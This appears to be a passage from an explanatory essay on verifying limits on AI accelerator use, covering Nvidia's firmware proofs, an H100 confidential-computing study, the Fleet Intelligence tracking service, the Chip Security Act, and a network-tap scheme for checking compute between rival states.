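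The GSP can access everything in the GPU, including memory, so a licence checker on another core would need protection from the GSP's firmware. Nvidia uses two kinds of barrier. One is a separation kernel, a very small operating system that divides the software on a core into partitions that shouldn't affect each other. The other is isolation circuits, which *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (Zabrocki, 2025) lists among Nvidia's custom security features. One type of isolation circuit, the IOPMP, checks whether a device such as a DMA engine may access the memory address it requests. Zabrocki, a director of offensive security at Nvidia, also mentions CHERI-like protection as a possible future step.

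### What has Nvidia proved?

The most detailed public account of Nvidia's proofs is AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a case study by the company that sells the tools Nvidia used. The proofs are about firmware. In late 2018, a small Nvidia team began rewriting two security programs in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. One of the programs was the root of trust for several other security processors. The team converted nearly all the code of both within three months. Nvidia has since used SPARK for boot ROM code, checks on the GPU's firmware and parts of an isolation kernel, which is probably the separation kernel described above.

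SPARK supports two kinds of proof, and the difference matters for a licence check. The basic kind shows that a program has no runtime errors, such as a number that overflows or a write past the end of an array. The other kind shows that a procedure meets its contract, a formal statement of what the procedure should do. A contract for the earlier `redeem` program might look like this, where `'Old` means the value before the call:

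```
procedure Redeem (Number : Natural; Valid : Boolean) with
  Post => (if Valid and Number > Last'Old
           then Budget = 4 and Last = Number
           else Budget = Budget'Old and Last = Last'Old);
```

If the programmer forgot to compare `Number` with `Last`, the procedure would accept the same licence again and again. It would still have no runtime errors, so the basic proof would succeed and only the proof of the contract would fail.

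Nvidia's managers mostly praise the basic kind of proof. One of them, James Xu, told AdaCore that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK. Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system at Nvidia, needed the stronger kind and proved that critical parts of his code match a model. Nvidia also says it proves that its root-of-trust programs conform to their specifications, but it doesn't appear to have published those specifications, so outsiders can't tell whether they include protection against rollback, for example.

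These proofs cover only source code, so the compiler, the RISC-V core and the isolation circuits remain in the trusted computing base. Buschardt's team left runtime checks off because they had proved all their properties. That makes sense if the processor works as specified, but the checks might have caught an error caused by a voltage glitch. Nvidia may also have private proofs about its circuits, but it appears to have published no security proof for a GPU's RTL.

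### What can outsiders check?

GPU confidential computing lets a cloud customer use a GPU without trusting the cloud company. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine, which encrypts data before sending it to the GPU over the computer's internal connection. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) investigated how well this works on an H100. They modified Nvidia's open-source driver to record its communication with the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents to work out what the closed parts do.

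Gu and colleagues couldn't establish for certain which processor signs the attestation reports. According to an Nvidia talk it is the FSP, but according to the patents it is SEC2. They also infer from the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the Linux documentation describes a Blackwell boot that doesn't involve SEC2. They argue that which processor signs the reports doesn't affect security, because customers have to trust both. A proof would still depend on the answer, because engineers need to know which circuits and firmware to verify.

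A scan of the control registers shows how far testing from outside can go. Confidential computing is supposed to hide most of these registers from the host. The team read the whole 16-megabyte address range, four bytes at a time, with the protection off and then on:

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
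| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 locations returned a non-zero value at first, but only 1,042 did with the protection on. This is good evidence that the protection works. However, the purpose of most of the remaining registers isn't public, and Gu and colleagues call on Nvidia to explain them. The scan also couldn't show what happens when software writes to a register, or whether a hidden register becomes accessible in some rare state, such as halfway through a reset. With the RTL, a model checker could cover all these cases by treating the address, the data and the starting state as unknowns.

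The researchers identified six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the commands sent to the GSP but not the bookkeeping for their queue. A hostile host could change the bookkeeping to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that coordinate memory wiping were also unprotected. Because the software is closed-source, the researchers couldn't determine whether data was safe on the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

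A limit on use couldn't rely on commands that an attacker can skip, unless the chip stops when a command fails to arrive. Confidential computing also relies on the software inside the customer's virtual machine being trustworthy, and a limit on use can't rely on that.

Attestation does carry over to this setting. The GPU signs a report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with values Nvidia publishes. A match shows that the chip has loaded firmware Nvidia approved, but not that the firmware is free of bugs or that the circuits enforce anything.

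### Open roots of trust

OpenTitan and Caliptra are much easier to check because anyone can read their RTL. OpenTitan has the stronger verification record, with the noninterference proof for Earl Grey, the fault proofs for its processor and the checks on masked cryptography. Caliptra's public code includes formal properties for some of its cryptographic blocks. These properties help show that a hash circuit computes the right hash, but showing that software can never read the vault of device secrets would require a noninterference proof covering the vault, the firmware and every connection between them.

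AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project, so its design may well end up in many accelerators. It is hard to tell from public documents which accelerators on sale already contain either block. Google, AMD and Amazon also design accelerators, but none appears to have published a formal proof about an accelerator's security circuits.

Even a fully verified Caliptra block would provide only part of a limit on use. It could check a licence and sign a report about the chip's firmware, but the accelerator's designer would still have to connect the block to the compute units and complete the Paths proof.

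### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use a service called Fleet Intelligence. The US Commerce Department could then check which chips these providers have and where the chips are. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

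The provider installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, it also collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which another Nvidia service checks every day or on demand. Nvidia doesn't offer this attestation in Fleet Intelligence for Hopper GPUs such as the H100, although the H100 can produce signed measurements.

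The signed measurements are much stronger evidence than the rest. A provider that controls the server can't forge them without the GPU's key, though it can refuse to send them. But the agent is open-source software on the provider's machine, so a dishonest provider could try to replace it with a version that invents temperatures or reports a busy GPU as idle.

Nvidia's location check is harder to assess because the company hasn't explained exactly how it will work. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays. In the location check described earlier, the chip itself signs each reply. If only the agent replies, a fast response shows where the server is but not whether a particular GPU is inside it.

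Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but doesn't control them. The agent is read-only, and Nvidia says that the software can't change the GPU's configuration and that its GPUs have no kill switches. If a provider removed the agent or sold the chips to a smuggler, the reports would stop but the chips would keep working.

Missing reports could still be useful, because if a provider has bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 send reports, inspectors know to ask about the other 1,000. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. But it hasn't disclosed penalties for providers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It also hasn't announced when the requirement will take effect, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

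### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of chip tracking. The version introduced in the Senate in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips for export. A House draft from July 2025 defined the mechanism as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular on-site audits.

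The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass that package. According to Eastland, the current measure would require exported chips to have either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China.

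A company might be able to comply with the law without changing its chips' circuits. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections and sworn statements among the permitted methods, alongside signals from the chip. The law would help to find diverted chips but not to disable them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, argued in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research estimating that the necessary firmware update would cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 servers at known locations,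 each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These figures, and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence, make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

Nvidia also objects that foreign customers may not buy chips they suspect of containing kill switches or backdoors. Transformer notes that checking location by timing signed replies requires neither. The objection is stronger against a licence gate, because whoever controls the licences could shut down a foreign customer's data centre. A proof could show that the gate accepts every genuine licence, but not that the issuer will keep granting them.

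Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This is much closer to a limit on use, but a check before connecting might not be enough. It would be like setting `budget` to 4 in the licence gate and never counting down. A chip that stayed connected would never need another licence, and one that worked offline might never need any.

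### Can someone verify a closed design?

If Congress did require a licence gate, a company could let outside auditors check it without publishing its RTL. The auditors could work at the company's offices on a computer with no network connection. They would bring their own solver and their own statement of the property to be proved, and the company's engineers would supply the inductive invariant. Finding that invariant might take months, but the auditors would only have to check it.

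The auditors would also need to read every assumption and repeat the equivalence check between the RTL and the netlist. The company could then publish the property, the assumptions and a hash of the netlist. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the design, but the company couldn't later substitute a different netlist without anyone noticing. Inspectors would still have to compare finished chips with the layout made from that netlist.

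Nvidia already uses proofs to shorten audits. Xu told AdaCore that when outside auditors ask whether they need to search the code for errors such as misused pointers, he can tell them they don't. When the proofs cover a limit on how a chip can be used, auditors should rerun the proofs themselves, because the company may benefit from a weak limit.

Another option is to publish only a small block containing the gate and the signature checker. As in the Earl Grey proof, a tool could treat everything outside the block as free inputs, so the result would hold whatever the secret circuits do. The confidential audit would then only have to answer a few questions about the rest of the chip:

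- Do the compute units always stop when `enable` is 0?
- Can the gate's clock stop while theirs keeps running?
- Can test or power circuits override the gate?

Answering the first question still requires the Paths proof, so publishing the block doesn't remove the hardest part of the work. It does let many more people look for mistakes in the part that handles licences. Confidential audits also need auditors whom everyone trusts. A company and its own government may be able to agree on auditors, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the result.

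### Checking the work instead of the chip

Rival governments could instead check what the chips compute, without trusting the chips. Cankaya proposes a system for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches risks from advanced AI. The country operating the data centre is the prover, and the country checking it is the verifier.

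1. An optical splitter copies all the traffic on the network link between a group of AI servers and the outside. The copy goes to a network tap, a simple device that can't be reprogrammed.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
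4. Computers belonging to each side check that the data match the hashes. They then run the same AI model on the same inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict, for example that the model was on an approved list.

The prover can't substitute harmless data afterwards, because different data would have a different hash. Checking even a small sample makes repeated cheating risky, as with the guarantee processor's random checks.

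Each side only has to trust its own computers. The verifier supplies the tap, but a second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover calculates the same hashes to check whether the tap has added anything. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or exact colour of its light, so the prover's equipment receives each signal and sends it out again as fresh light. The verifier also gets a copy of this fresh light, to check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides need to inspect the splitters, but these can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together.

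Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to building AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty trust, and in Cankaya's view they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An RTL proof isn't enough to establish that trust, because it doesn't cover hardware trojans.

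Cankaya considers formal verification the only way to make a processor safe from all software attacks, but thinks it is practical only for very small processors. The system would therefore use a small verified device for jobs such as comparing bits and checking signatures, and fast unverified processors to rerun the AI models.

Rerunning a model exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of operations and gets identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU. The checking process can also leak information, because the verifier's computer can reveal one bit of secret data by deliberately reporting an error. The two sides would need to agree on how many errors to allow before someone investigates.

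The approach also depends on controlling the building, because all outside communication has to pass through a tapped link. Guards, cameras and sensors must ensure that nobody adds a cable or a radio transmitter. Cankaya would not tap the much faster links between accelerators, because that would be more expensive and could slow them down. A forbidden workload that sends nothing out of the building might therefore leave no trace at the tap. Cankaya suggests optional checks of the servers' memory as further evidence.

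Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets, and the draft asks outside experts to look for mistakes. Mechanisms built into new accelerators would take years to become widespread, so taps look more practical for a treaty that has to start soon. Taps do nothing about a smuggled chip in an undeclared data centre, where a limit would have to be built into the chip itself.
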